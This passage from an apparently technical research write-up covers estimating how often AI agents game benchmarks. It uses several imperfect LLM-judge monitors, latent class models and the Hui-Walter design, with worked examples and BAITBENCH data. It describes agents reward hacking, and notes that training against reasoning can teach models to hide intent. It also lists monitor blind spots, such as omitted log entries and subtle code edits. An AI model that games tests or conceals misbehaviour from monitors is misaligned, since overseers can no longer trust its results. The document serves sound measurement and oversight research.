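The 20% row implies twice as much gaming as the true row but the same four counts, and all of its error rates are plausible. For example, a judge could believably catch half of the gamed runs and wrongly accuse one clean run in forty. A program that maximises the likelihood would stop at one of these solutions, with no statistical reason to prefer it to the others.

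The evaluator could estimate the prevalence if two more quantities were known, such as the monitors' false-alarm rates. If these were 0.05 for monitor A and 0.10 for monitor B, the first formula would give π/(1 − π) = 0.075 × 0.05/0.03375 = 1/9, so π = 0.10. As with the Rogan-Gladen correction, small errors in these inputs matter. Using 0.08 instead of 0.10 for monitor B raises the estimated prevalence to 13.5%, and using 0.12 lowers it to 6.3%.

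Limits on the error rates also help. An evaluator who was sure only that the two monitors' false-alarm rates were at most 0.05 and 0.10 could conclude that the prevalence is at least 10%. Similarly, lower limits on the sensitivities would set an upper limit on the prevalence. Bayesian analysts include such knowledge through prior distributions. Evaluators can also collect a second group of runs with a different prevalence.

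Running the agents more often does not narrow the range. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, met this problem when they planned a survey of infection with the parasitic worm *Strongyloides* among refugees. They had an antibody test, microscopy, and prior estimates of the prevalence and of both tests' error rates. They wanted a 95% interval for the prevalence that was 10 percentage points wide, but even an infinite sample would have left it about 30 points wide. When they added a hypothetical third test, with a sensitivity and a specificity each between 0.6 and 0.8, a sample of 5,660 people brought the average width down to 10 points, even though this test was less sensitive than the antibody test and less specific than microscopy.

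### How a third monitor fixes the prevalence

With monitor C there are three covariances, one for each pair. Write v for π(1 − π), the variance of D. Then

cAB = v·JA·JB, cAC = v·JA·JC, cBC = v·JB·JC

In the example, the three covariances are 0.03375, 0.0324 and 0.0216. Together with the three flag rates, they give six equations for seven unknowns. If we knew the prevalence v, the covariances would give each J, and the flag rates would then give the error rates.

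The flag rates and covariances in the example are compatible with any prevalence from 6.2%, where A would miss nothing, to 18.2%, where C would never raise a false alarm. An evaluation that publishes only flag rates and pairwise overlaps leaves this whole range open. Each prevalence in the range implies a different expected number of runs flagged by all three monitors. The expected number is 262 at a prevalence of 8%, 241 at 10%, and 207 at 15%, so the observed number determines the prevalence.

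The corresponding equation uses the third central moment T, which is the average over all runs of (yA − μA)(yB − μB)(yC − μC). It measures how far the number of triple flags departs from what the flag rates and pairwise covariances would produce by themselves:

T = P(+ + +) − μA·cBC − μB·cAC − μC·cAB − μA·μB·μC

The flag rates are 0.125, 0.15 and 0.068, so T = 0.02409 − 0.01113 = 0.01296. To relate T to the prevalence, split each monitor's deviation into two parts: yⱼ − μⱼ = Jⱼ(D − π) + eⱼ. The error eⱼ averages zero within each class and is unrelated to the other monitors' errors there. In the product of three deviations, every term that contains an e averages out, and what remains is

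T = JA·JB·JC × (average of (D − π)³) = v(1 − 2π)·JA·JB·JC

Squaring T and dividing by the product of the covariances removes all the J's at once:

T²/(cAB·cAC·cBC) = (1 − 2π)²/v = 1/v − 4

The last step uses (1 − 2π)² = 1 − 4v. Solving for v gives

v = 1/(4 + T²/(cAB·cAC·cBC))

Ameur and colleagues derive this formula for three LLM judges of agent runs. In the example, the ratio is 0.01296²/(0.03375 × 0.0324 × 0.0216) = 7.11, so v = 1/11.11 = 0.09. Prevalences of 10% and 90% both have this variance. Because T is positive and each J is assumed to be positive, 1 − 2π must also be positive, so the prevalence is 10%.

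The rest is arithmetic. For monitor A,

JA² = cAB·cAC/(v·cBC) = 0.5625

so JA = 0.75. The false-alarm rate is μA − πJA = 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05, and the sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.75 = 0.80. The same steps return J = 0.50 for B, with error rates that match Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.90, and J = 0.48 for C, with Se = 0.50 and Sp = 0.98. Nobody had to label a single run.

Pepe and Janes derived equivalent formulas in 2005 and found it odd that, given the associations between the tests, the rates at which the tests came out positive had no effect on the estimated prevalence. They wrote that they did not yet have an intuitive explanation. The algebra above provides one. The ratio T/√(cAB·cAC·cBC) equals (1 − 2π)/√v, which is the skewness of D, a standard measure of how lopsided its distribution is. When half the runs are gamed, D is symmetric and the ratio is zero. When gaming is rare, D is nearly always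 0 and occasionally 1, so its distribution is very lopsided. With three independent monitors, the evaluator can measure this skewness from their joint flags without observing D. The evaluator needs the flag rates only afterwards, to divide each J between sensitivity and specificity.

The result extends to any number of monitors. According to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014), flag rates, pairwise covariances and third moments determine the prevalence and every classifier's error rates. Repeated verdicts from one judge could also work in principle. If every verdict has the same sensitivity and specificity, there are only three unknowns, and Zhang and Martinez prove that three conditionally independent verdicts per item identify them. In practice, a judge that misreads a run once tends to misread it again, so independence is hardest to defend here.

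Three monitors give seven free probabilities, and the model has seven unknowns, so the fitted model will usually match the observed counts exactly, whether or not the monitors' errors are independent. Pepe and Janes stress that data from three tests can't reveal a failure of the independence assumption. An exact fit is therefore no evidence that the estimated prevalence is right.

### The mirror solution

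The formula for v gave two possible prevalences, and we chose between them using the sign of J. The second solution comes from exchanging the names "gamed" and "clean". The prevalence becomes 90%, each monitor's new sensitivity is its old false-alarm rate, and its new specificity is its old miss rate. For monitor A, this means Se = 0.05 and Sp = 0.20. The model still predicts exactly the same count for every pattern, because it contains the same two groups of runs under different names. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, call this "label swapping" and note that it affects every model with hidden classes.

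The choice is usually easy. Walter and Franco (2008) applied a latent class model to genetic tests of the same women's samples by laboratories in Montreal, São Paulo and London. In *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation*, they recommend the solution that agrees with outside knowledge, since a sensitivity of 90% is almost certainly more plausible than a false-positive rate of 90%. The model can also fix the choice by requiring J to be positive, because swapping the names reverses the sign of every J.

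A positive J is a weaker requirement than being right more than half the time on each kind of run. Zhang and Martinez's smallest judge accepted 79% of wrong answers but 88% of right ones, so its J was positive. For gaming, the exception would usually be in the other direction, because careful monitors often catch fewer than half of the gamed runs. An evaluator who forced every sensitivity above 0.5 would exclude these monitors from the start.

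With three informative monitors, the evaluator needs to know the sign of J for only one of them. If C alone flagged clean runs more often than gamed ones, its covariances with A and B would be negative while cAB stayed positive. The evaluator would see that C disagreed with the other two, and could use the model to estimate C's negative J.

The main danger is that all the monitors flag honest runs more often than gamed ones. Suppose that three conditionally independent monitors had the error rates of the language model in the BenchShield experiment, whose J was about −0.28. If the true prevalence was 10%, a latent class model that required positive J would report 90%, with Se = 0.625 and Sp = 0.65. Most evaluators would question that figure. At a true prevalence of 40%, however, the model would report 60%, and evaluators could not detect the mistake from the verdicts.

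### Why counting equations is not enough

The counting rule gives the right answer for three monitors and two classes, but it isn't a proof. Equations can overlap in what they determine, leaving some combination of unknowns free even when there seem to be enough equations. Leo Goodman pointed this out for latent class models in 1974. In *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* (2010), Jones, Johnson and colleagues observed that people still commonly believed the counting rule.

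Goodman's example matters for anyone who wants to split runs into more than two classes. Suppose an evaluator has four monitors and three classes, such as honest work, gaming, and the heuristic programs that *EvilGenie* put in a separate category. Each monitor has a flag rate in each class, which makes 12 unknowns, and the class sizes add two more. The 16 possible patterns of flags supply 15 free probabilities. Although that is one more than the number of unknowns, Allman and colleagues explain that the distributions this model can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions. A curve of different solutions therefore fits the same data equally well, and adding runs does not show which one is correct.

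A more demanding check is whether small changes in the unknowns always change the predicted probabilities. If they do, the model is *locally* identifiable, meaning that no nearby solution fits equally well. A distant solution still may, such as the mirror solution, which is harmless only because we know where it is. *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes* (2021) notes that ruling out all distant solutions means solving a system of nonlinear equations, often case by case. Duan, Cao and colleagues did this with computer algebra for several of the models that Jones and colleagues had examined only locally, and confirmed that each has a single solution.

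A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives a general condition under which the basic latent class model has a unique solution, apart from the names of the classes. Allman and colleagues used it to work out how many monitors are enough. The theorem uses a number for each of three monitors that describes how distinct the classes are in that monitor's verdicts. With two classes and yes-or-no verdicts, the number is 2 if the monitor flags the classes at different rates and 1 if it flags them at the same rate. The solution is unique if the three numbers add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of classes. With two classes the threshold is 6, so all three monitors must have a nonzero J to meet the condition. Two monitors cannot meet it because the theorem requires three separate sources of evidence.

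An evaluator with more than three monitors can combine them into three groups and treat each group's combined verdict as a single monitor with more possible outcomes. With this grouping, 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes-or-no monitors suffice for r classes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The formula gives three monitors for two classes and five for three classes, so an evaluator who wants to estimate honest work, heuristics and gaming separately should plan for at least five.

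Allman and colleagues qualify the rule by saying that the parameters are identifiable for *almost all* values. The exceptions satisfy some exact equation, such as JC = 0, so they take up no volume in the space of possible values. Someone who picked prevalence and error rates at random would have zero probability of landing on one. For two classes and three monitors, the formulas above show that the exceptions occur when the prevalence is 0 or 1, or when any monitor's J is 0. If C flags gamed and clean runs equally often, for example, then cAC, cBC and T are all zero. The ratio that gave the prevalence becomes 0/0, and the evaluator is left with the two-monitor range of 4.3% to 35.7%.

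Allman and colleagues conclude that analysts are unlikely to run into identifiability problems in practice, which is true of exact failures. But the parameter values in studies of gaming are not picked at random, and many lie close to values where identifiability fails, because gaming can be rare and a monitor can be barely better than chance.

### Weak monitors and rare gaming

Near an exception, the model is identifiable, but estimating it takes a lot of data. In the running example, with all 10,000 runs and monitors A, B and C, the usual large-sample approximation gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if the evaluator knew the true status of every run. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would be about 2.1 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%.

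If C instead flags 10% of gamed runs and 5% of clean ones, its J is 0.05, and the standard error with 10,000 runs rises to about 4.3 points. Bringing it back to 0.7 would take around 400,000 runs. A and B are as good as before, but T and two of the three covariances have shrunk to about a tenth of their former size, so sampling error hides the small differences that separate one prevalence from another. Adding a third monitor just to satisfy the counting rule therefore helps very little if that monitor barely distinguishes gamed runs from clean ones.

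Lower prevalence has a similar effect. If agents gamed only 1% of the 10,000 runs, the original three monitors would unanimously flag just 25 of them. The standard error would fall to about 0.34 percentage points, but that is a third of the prevalence, and the 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.7%. With only 1,000 runs, the standard error would exceed the prevalence. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) shows more generally that the number of observations needed grows at least as fast as a power of the inverse of the separation between the classes, and that this power rises with the number of classes.

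Zhang and Martinez observed the effect of J in real verdicts. They ran seven language models as judges of 250 answers under three prompts, with ten verdicts per answer, and fitted a latent class model that allowed for correlation between a judge's repeated verdicts. They then compared the estimated share of correct answers with human labels in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and data set:

| J of the judge | Combinations | Average error in the estimated prevalence |
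|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 14 | 33.5 points |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 12.0 points |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 4.6 points |
| above 0.8 | 10 | 2.7 points |

Seven combinations in the first row had a zero or negative J, so they did not meet the model's requirement of a positive J. Repeated verdicts from one judge are also a harder case than verdicts from three different monitors. Even so, the table suggests that a positive J is a poor standard for choosing monitors, because a monitor with J = 0.1 meets the conditions of every identifiability theorem but adds almost no information.

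Error rates can take more data to estimate than prevalence, because every run provides information about prevalence but only gamed runs provide information about sensitivity. Dendukuri and colleagues planned a study of a new genetic test for linking tuberculosis cases, alongside two existing tests, one of which had a sensitivity of only 19% to 39%. Even with all three tests, they would have needed 17,300 cases to estimate the new test's error rates with intervals averaging 10 percentage points wide. They concluded it would be better to study the two existing tests first.

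In another of their scenarios, estimating a new test's sensitivity with the same precision required 2,120 people when the prevalence was unknown in advance, and 416 when the prior put it near 70%. The equivalent for gaming would be to estimate the monitors' sensitivity on tasks that tempt agents to game them, where many runs are gamed. Those estimates carry over to ordinary tasks only if the monitors make errors at the same rates on both.

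## Using two groups of runs: the Hui-Walter design

Two monitors are enough to estimate the prevalence of gaming in two groups of runs if each monitor's error rates are the same in both groups, as Hui and Walter showed for medical tests. A *group* here means any set of runs with its own prevalence, such as the runs of one agent or one family of tasks.

With one group, two monitors supply three free probabilities for five unknowns. A second group supplies three more and adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, because the four error rates stay the same. That makes six free probabilities for six unknowns. The design rests on three conditions:

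- The two groups have different prevalences.
- Each monitor has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in both groups.
- The monitors' verdicts are conditionally independent within each group.

### Solving the running example

Group 1 is the invented set of 10,000 runs that monitors A and B read earlier, with a prevalence of 10%. Group 2 is another 10,000 runs, on tasks where agents gamed 40% of the time. Monitor A still has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95, and monitor B still has Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.90.

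| Verdicts | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both flag | 525 | 1,950 |
| only A flags | 725 | 1,550 |
| only B flags | 975 | 1,050 |
| neither flags | 7,775 | 5,450 |

Between the groups, A's flag rate rises from 0.125 to 0.35 and B's from 0.15 to 0.30. A flag rate is f + J·π, and f is the same in both groups, so subtraction removes it:

(π₂ − π₁)·JA = 0.225 and (π₂ − π₁)·JB = 0.15

We don't yet know JA or JB, but JB must be two thirds of JA. The remaining equations come from the covariance of the two monitors' flags in each group, which equals π(1 − π)·JA·JB with that group's π. The covariances are c₁ = 0.03375 in group 1 and c₂ = 0.195 − 0.35 × 0.30 = 0.09 in group 2.

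Let u = π₁·JA, the part of A's flag rate in group 1 that gaming adds to the false alarms. Then π₁·JB = (2/3)u, and in group 2 the corresponding part of A's flag rate is π₂·JA = u + 0.225. Written in terms of u, the two covariances are

0.03375 = u·JB − (2/3)u²

0.09 = (u + 0.225)·JB − (2/3)(u + 0.225)²

Solving the upper equation for JB and substituting it into the lower one leaves a quadratic:

u² + 0.6u − 0.050625 = 0

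The roots of the quadratic are 0.075 and −0.675. With u = 0.075, the upper equation gives JB = 0.50, so JA = 0.75. The prevalences are π₁ = 0.075/0.75 = 10% and π₂ = 0.30/0.75 = 40%, and A's false-alarm rate is 0.125 − 0.075 = 0.05. The other root gives the mirror solution, in which both J's are negative and the prevalences are 90% and 60%. For other data, the quadratic is dB·u² + (c₂ − c₁ + dA·dB)·u − c₁·dA = 0, where dA and dB are the differences between the groups' flag rates for A and B.

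The answer comes from a quadratic for a geometric reason. In every group, the probabilities of the four verdict patterns are a weighted average of their probabilities among gamed runs and among clean runs, and only the weight π changes from group to group. All groups therefore lie on one straight line from an all-clean group to an all-gamed one, and two groups with different prevalences determine that line. The covariance of the flags is zero at exactly two points on the line, and these are its ends because the flags are conditionally independent. In the example, A flags 5% of runs at one end and 80% at the other.

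Without conditional independence, the line stays where it is, but any two points on it that enclose the observed groups could be its ends. More groups would only add points to the same line. Toft, Jørgensen and Højsgaard (2005), in *Diagnosing diagnostic tests*, warn that adding tests or populations cannot repair a model that drops the assumption altogether.

If the prevalences are equal, the two groups coincide and there is no line to extend. The evaluator is left with the range of 4.3% to 35.7% that two monitors gave for group 1, so splitting one group at random does not help. If the prevalences differ only slightly, the model is identifiable but its estimates are imprecise, as Toft and colleagues found in simulations. In the running example, the large-sample standard error for group 1 is about 0.7 percentage points, the same as when monitor C was added to group 1. If the prevalence in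 group 2 were 15% instead of 40%, the standard error would be 2.4 points, and the evaluator would need nearly twelve times as many runs to bring it back to 0.7.

### When a monitor does worse in one group

Now suppose that gaming in group 2 is subtler, and monitor A catches only 50% of it there. Nothing else changes. The expected counts in group 2 become 1,230 runs flagged by both monitors, 1,070 by A alone, 1,770 by B alone and 5,930 by neither. The Hui-Walter model still reproduces all eight counts exactly, but with the wrong values:

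| | True value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, group 1 | 10% | 19.2% |
| Prevalence, group 2 | 40% | 46.2% |
| Sensitivity of A | 0.80 in group 1, 0.50 in group 2 | 0.44 |
| Specificity of A | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity of B | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Specificity of B | 0.90 | 0.957 |

A's flag rate now rises by 10.5 points between the groups instead of 22.5, while B's still rises by 15. Because the model assumes that A's sensitivity is the same in both groups, the smaller rise lowers the estimate of that sensitivity for both. At the lower sensitivity, A's 12.5% flag rate in group 1 implies that it missed a lot of gaming there, so the estimated gaming rate for group 1 nearly doubles, even though A worked normally in that group.

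A Rogan-Gladen correction with A's old error rates would give the correct 10% for group 1 and an incorrect 24% for group 2, so the error would stay in the group where A's sensitivity changed. In the Hui-Walter design, by contrast, a problem in one group spreads to both because each group helps to estimate the error rates for the other.

The bias can also run the other way. If A caught 50% of gaming in group 1 and 80% in group 2, the model would estimate prevalences of 5.6% and 37.0% and a sensitivity of 0.86 for A. In both cases the fitted sensitivity lies outside the range between the two true values. This may be surprising, because Toft and colleagues found estimates drawn towards the sensitivity in the high-prevalence population, where most of the infected individuals are.

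Branscum, Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *On the Interpretation of Test Sensitivity in the Two-Test Two-Population Problem*, worked out when each happens. If one test never gives a false positive, the estimate is close to a weighted mean of the two sensitivities. In the running example, if B never flagged a clean run, every run that B flagged would be gamed, and A's sensitivity would be the share of those runs that A also flagged. This share is 480 of 600 (80%) in group 1 and 1,200 of 2,400 (50%) in group 2. The overall share is 56%, which is closer to the figure for group 2, the group with more gaming.

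Branscum and colleagues found that if neither test is perfectly specific, the estimated sensitivity of the affected test lies above both true sensitivities or below both. The estimates of prevalence and of the other test's specificity are also wrong, as in the table above. The only remedy they knew of was prior information about at least two of the unknowns. Few monitors of gaming have perfect specificity, so evaluators should expect this case.

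### Testing for equal error rates with a third group

Two groups can't reveal the problem because the model then has six equations and six unknowns. A third group adds three free probabilities and one unknown, for a total of nine equations and seven unknowns. The two extra equations require the third group's probabilities to lie on the line through those of the other two groups.

Suppose a third group of 10,000 runs has a prevalence of 25%, and A again catches 80% of gaming. B flags 2,250 of these runs. On the line through group 1 and the altered group 2, a group with that many flags from B would have 1,775 flags from A, but A flags 2,375. The difference is too large to be sampling error, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong. The evaluator could not tell from the misfit alone which group was the odd one, or whether A's sensitivity or a shared error differed between groups.

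However, a good fit is less informative than a bad one. Suppose agents game 8% of runs blatantly in every group, and subtly game another 2%, 32% and 17% of runs in groups 1, 2 and 3. A catches 90% of blatant gaming and 40% of subtle gaming, while B catches 60% of both. A's overall sensitivity is then 0.80, 0.50 and 0.56 in the three groups, but the groups still lie exactly on one line. The model fits perfectly, yet it estimates gaming rates of 19%, 46% and 33% when the true rates are 10%, 40% and 25%. Adding more groups of the same kind would not help. This pattern seems quite plausible for agents, because harder tasks could increase subtle gaming without increasing blatant gaming.

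Extra monitors make the test stronger. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* (Gonçalves, Subtil and colleagues, 2012) analysed the results of three malaria tests on 3,317 people in São Tomé and Príncipe, divided into four groups by age and fever. That gives 28 free probabilities, while a model with the same error rates in every group has only 10 unknowns. The paper checked each model with a Bayesian p-value, which compares the misfit of the real data with that of data simulated from the model. A value near 0 or 1 signals a poor fit. The p-value was 0.000 for the equal-rates model and 0.703 for a model that let most error rates differ between groups.

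The estimates from their final analysis suggest a reason. Microscopy detected about 96% of infections in older people with a fever, but only 51% in children under five without one. Malaria is generally easier to detect in people who carry more parasites. A monitor may likewise do well on agents whose gaming is frequent and crude within a run, and badly on agents that need just one small trick.

An evaluator with three monitors can also drop the assumption of equal error rates and fit each group separately. Louzada, Pereira and colleagues (2014) state in *Modeling Without a Gold Standard* that if error rates can vary by group, at least three conditionally independent tests are necessary, however many groups there are. They applied such a model to four blood tests for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. One group of donors had clearly positive or repeatedly negative results, and the other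 had borderline results. Two of the tests had an estimated specificity of 97% in the clear-cut group and 79% in the borderline group. These estimates also assume independent errors, but a similar drop seems likely when evaluators test monitors on obvious examples of gaming and honest work and then apply them to ambiguous runs.

### Evidence that error rates move

The judges of web agents whose sensitivity fell on long runs show how large such differences can be. Ameur and colleagues give the figures for each judge, which come from the benchmark AgentRewardBench:

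| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
|---|---|---|
| AER | 0.840 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.884 | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.876 | 0.477 |

One agent's runs can be longer than another's, so two agents would often be a poor pair of groups for these judges. When the analysis measured a judge's error rates on all agents but one and used them to correct the remaining agent's success rate, the error in the corrected rate ranged from −18.6 to +9.7 points. The judges were looking for success, not gaming, and Ameur and colleagues took the numbers from earlier work without rerunning it. The figures also don't show that length itself caused the drop, since long runs may be harder to judge for other reasons. Whatever the cause, a Hui-Walter analysis assumes that a judge's error rates are the same in both groups, and any difference violates that assumption.

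Hiding the agent's name from the judge does not make the judge's average error rates equal across agents, because the agents produce different runs. Ameur and colleagues assume that the judge treats identical runs the same way, whoever produced them. Even so, in their simulated benchmark of four agents, a correction that used one pair of error rates for all agents never recovered the true ranking in 250 repetitions.

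Training can change a monitor's sensitivity even within one model. OpenAI found that strong, direct supervision of a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while still misbehaving. A judge that relies on the reasoning would then catch a smaller share of the gaming. An evaluator who used early and late versions of the model as the two groups, with that judge as a monitor, would have the same problem as in the example where A's sensitivity is 0.80 in one group and 0.50 in the other.

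Labs try to avoid such training, but it sometimes happens by accident. Google says in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against its monitors. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of one Anthropic model's written reasoning to the reward function, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

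It is less certain that limited exposure of this kind makes reasoning much harder to monitor. OpenAI investigated similar accidents in its own training and presented evidence that they had not damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with that analysis. An evaluator usually can't find out which agents' reasoning was exposed or how much the exposure mattered, which is an argument against using monitors that depend on reasoning to compare agents.

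### Choosing the groups

A useful pair of groups has very different prevalences of gaming but similar kinds of gamed runs and similar kinds of honest ones. These aims often conflict, because whatever makes agents game more tends to change how they game.

*Different agents* on the same tasks often have very different flag rates. In BAITBENCH, the benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, the rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The risk is that agents also differ in run length, coding style and what they write about their work.

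Giving the two groups *different prompts* keeps the agent and the tasks the same. Prasad and colleagues gave half of the runs an extra rule that told agents not to rely on leaks or other shortcuts. The rule reduced the average flag rate across all agents from 60.2% to 54.0%, which is too small a gap for precise estimates. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, a more promising gap.

But the rule also changed what the agents wrote. Among 238 matched pairs of runs that both judges considered gamed under either prompt, the share in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it openly questioned the method's validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The rule would probably make gaming easier to detect for a monitor that reads the agent's comments. A monitor that checks only the submitted code is more likely to have the same sensitivity with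 and without the rule.

*Different task families* can have the largest gaps in gaming rates, but they also make it most doubtful that each judge's error rates are the same in both groups. The judges' average flag rate was 72.5% on BAITBENCH's near-duplicate tasks and 16.3% on its no-signal tasks, where the labels are coin flips. Their agreement also fell, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 to 0.52, which Prasad and colleagues attribute to the judges' different thresholds for what counts as noise. Solving the Hui-Walter equations with these two families as the groups gives both judges a sensitivity slightly above 1, which is impossible. Sampling error could account for such a small excess, but so could a difference in the judges' error rates between the families.

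*A group known to be clean* lets the evaluator relax the assumption of equal error rates. It contains no gamed runs, so the monitors' sensitivities don't matter there, and only their false-alarm rates have to match those in the other group. If A and B flag 500 and 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs, their false-alarm rates are 5% and 10%, and the evaluator can compute the 10% prevalence of group 1 directly. The evaluator can also check independence by counting the clean runs that both monitors flag. If false alarms are independent, there should be about 50 such runs, so a much higher number would suggest that the monitors share errors or that the group isn't clean.

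It is hard to know that a group is clean. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) gives a successful cheating rate of 0% and an attempt rate of 0.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so those runs could serve as the clean group. If those attempts were the only gaming, treating the runs as clean would lower the estimate for group 1 only from 10% to 9.3%. But the rates depend on how Google detected cheating. If the true rate of gaming was 2%, the estimate for group 1 would fall to 6.6%. A and B would then both flag about 145 of 10,000 supposedly clean runs, twice as many as if their flags were unrelated, which would suggest that the group was not clean.

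Even a group with no gamed runs can bias the estimate if its honest runs are less likely to be wrongly flagged than those in the other group. If A wrongly flagged 2% of Carbon's runs but 5% of the honest runs in group 1, the estimate for group 1 would be 13.5%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by running the same agent on a copy of the tasks with the known loopholes closed, although the agent may find others. The reverse approach uses tasks such as those of ImpossibleBench, a programming benchmark whose tests agents can pass only by cheating. Passing runs there are certainly gamed, so they help estimate sensitivity, but only to the kind of gaming that those tests allow.

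### The BAITBENCH verdicts

Prasad and colleagues published enough counts to try the design on real verdicts. In their near-duplicate tasks, every row of the public test data has close copies in the training data with the same target value. An agent can therefore look up the answers instead of predicting them, which gives a high score on the public data but fails on held-out data. The monitors are the study's two original LLM judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

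Neither judge flagged any of Kimi's 60 runs on these tasks. Of the 360 runs by the other six agents, the Claude judge flagged 301 and the GPT judge 308, and their verdicts matched on 350. The published totals for each agent imply the following counts:

| Verdicts | Kimi | Other six agents |
|---|---|---|
| both judges flag | 0 | 301 |
| only the Claude judge flags | 0 | 0 |
| only the GPT judge flags | 0 | 7 |
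| neither flags | 60 | 52 |

The bottom row includes three runs that neither judge flagged but on which their verdicts differed, presumably because one judge answered "unclear".

Because neither judge flagged a run in Kimi's group, the model sets both false-alarm rates to zero. Every flagged run then counts as gamed, and the estimate for the other agents reduces to the capture-recapture formula, which gives 301 × 308/301 = 308 gamed runs, a prevalence of 85.6%. The estimated sensitivity is 100% for the GPT judge and 97.7% for the Claude judge. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that both judges are nearly perfect monitors and that prevalence can be estimated precisely without human labels.

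Kimi's runs add little to the estimate's precision, which comes almost entirely from assuming that the judges' errors are unrelated (conditional independence). Because the Claude judge never flagged a run that the GPT judge did not, this assumption and positive J's already limit the prevalence among the other six agents to between 83.6% and 85.6%.

That assumption is hard to believe here. Both judges read the same packaged evidence, which included each submission's score on the held-out data. Both also had the same instructions to classify a run as gamed if it showed the gap between public and held-out scores that the shortcut produces. Two judges who apply the same rule to the same two numbers will usually agree, whether or not the rule is right for that run.

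A human reviewer checked 23 difficult runs on which the two judges agreed, and confirmed their verdict in 18. This result is also difficult to reconcile with a model in which the judges almost never share an error. However, 5 out of 23 is not an estimate of how often the judges are wrong together, because Prasad and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose and the reviewer may have made mistakes too.

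Prasad and colleagues report that Kimi logged no experiments in any of its near-duplicate runs under the prompt with the validity rule. They could not tell whether it had made little effort or its responses had been cut off. A judge is unlikely to accuse an agent that has done almost nothing, so a false-alarm rate of zero on these runs is weak evidence of how often the judge would wrongly accuse an agent that works hard and honestly, writes a lot of code and gets a suspiciously good score.

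The true prevalence on these tasks may still be near 86%. The planted shortcut leaves a large gap in the scores, so it should be fairly easy to recognise. In that case, the reason to trust the figure is how the tasks were built, and the latent class model adds almost nothing.

The no-signal tasks are a harder test because the evidence is more ambiguous. On these tasks, the Claude judge flagged 49 of 420 runs and the GPT judge flagged 88, with 41 in common. Even if the judges' errors are independent, those counts are compatible with any prevalence from 9.5% to 25.0%. The errors may also be correlated, since both judges see the same score and could mistake a lucky one for gaming. In the smallest version of the task, the public test set has only 20 rows, and random guesses get at least 12 of them right about a quarter of the time.

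A design better suited to these tasks would have the two tests use different evidence. A fixed rule could flag runs with a large gap between public and held-out scores, while an LLM judge read the submitted code without seeing any scores. Runs by one active agent with and without the validity rule could serve as the two groups, provided that the judge did not read the agent's comments. Adding a third prompt that produced a different prevalence would let the evaluator at least partly test whether the error rates had stayed the same.

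## How errors shared by monitors bias the estimate

The BAITBENCH estimates depended almost entirely on the assumption of conditional independence, which monitors of gaming are likely to violate. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why medical tests often violate it. Tests may work in similar ways, for example by measuring the same biomarker, and every test's sensitivity may depend on how severe the disease is.

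LLM judges can make the same errors on agent runs because they usually read the same log. If the log omits a network request, none of them can see that the agent downloaded the answers. They also often follow the same prompt, and if it lists deleted test files as a warning sign, they may all wrongly flag an agent that deleted them while tidying up after honest work. Judges built on related models may overlook the same things. Judges can also make the same errors because some runs are hard to judge. One altered constant in a long program is easy to overlook, and honest code that happens to contain an expected output looks suspicious.

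Severity can make the results of two tests correlate even when laboratories run the tests separately. *Bayesian analysis and classification of two Enzyme-Linked Immunosorbent Assay (ELISA) tests* (Zhang, Chaloner and colleagues, 2010) analysed two tests for the same antibody in 100 blood samples. In samples where neither test was blocked from detecting the antibody, the readings had an estimated correlation of about 0.56, because both tests measure how much antibody is present. The amount of evidence an agent leaves behind probably makes monitors' results correlate in a similar way.

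Monitors can share two kinds of errors, which have opposite effects on the estimated prevalence. Two monitors have *shared misses* when they overlook the same gamed runs more often than conditional independence predicts, and *shared false alarms* when they flag the same clean runs more often than it predicts. Let κ₁ be the covariance of two monitors' flags among gamed runs, and κ₀ their covariance among clean runs. Under conditional independence, both are zero.

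### Both kinds of error in the running example

In the invented set of 10,000 runs, 1,000 are gamed. Monitor A catches 80% of these and monitor B catches 60%. If their errors are unrelated, both monitors flag the same 480 gamed runs and miss the same 80. If κ₁ is 0.10 instead of 0, they both flag the same 580 and miss the same 180, although neither monitor's sensitivity has changed.

For shared false alarms, suppose that κ₁ is zero and κ₀ is 0.02. With unrelated errors, A and B would both flag 45 of the 9,000 clean runs, but now they both flag 225. In each case, monitor C's errors remain unrelated to those of A and B. The expected counts are:

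| A B C | Unrelated errors | Shared misses | Shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 240.9 | 290.9 | 244.5 |
| + + − | 284.1 | 334.1 | 460.5 |
| + − + | 168.1 | 118.1 | 164.5 |
| + − − | 556.9 | 506.9 | 380.5 |
| − + + | 77.1 | 27.1 | 73.5 |
| − + − | 897.9 | 847.9 | 721.5 |
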